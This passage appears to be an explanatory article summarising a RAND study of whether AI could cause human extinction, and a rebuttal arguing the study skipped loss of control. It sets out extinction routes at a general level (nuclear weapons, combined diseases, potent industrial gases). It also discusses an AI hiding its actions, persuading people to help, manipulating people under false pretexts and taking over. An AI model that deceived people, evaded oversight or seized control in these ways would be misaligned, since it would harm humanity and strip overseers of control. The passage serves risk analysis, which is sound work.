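In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND studied the most extreme outcome, human extinction. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

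They concluded that an AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. A combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They also found that a few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases, which warm the climate far more strongly than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could get them made without anyone stopping it.

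The team found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing it;
- control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed.

The aim concerns motive, and the other three concern power. Vermeer calls extinction immensely challenging to bring about, but not absurd.

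Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that RAND's team skipped the decisive event, the loss of control. An AI that already ruled could order some people to kill others, or have a few of them build weapons under a false pretext, and it would have no reason to hurry. This argument makes extinction easier by assuming that the AI has already won, so it doesn't explain how the AI would win. But it shows why RAND's findings offer limited reassurance about takeover. An AI that wanted to rule would not have to reach every isolated village or survive the collapse of society, because it could leave people alive to run the power stations.
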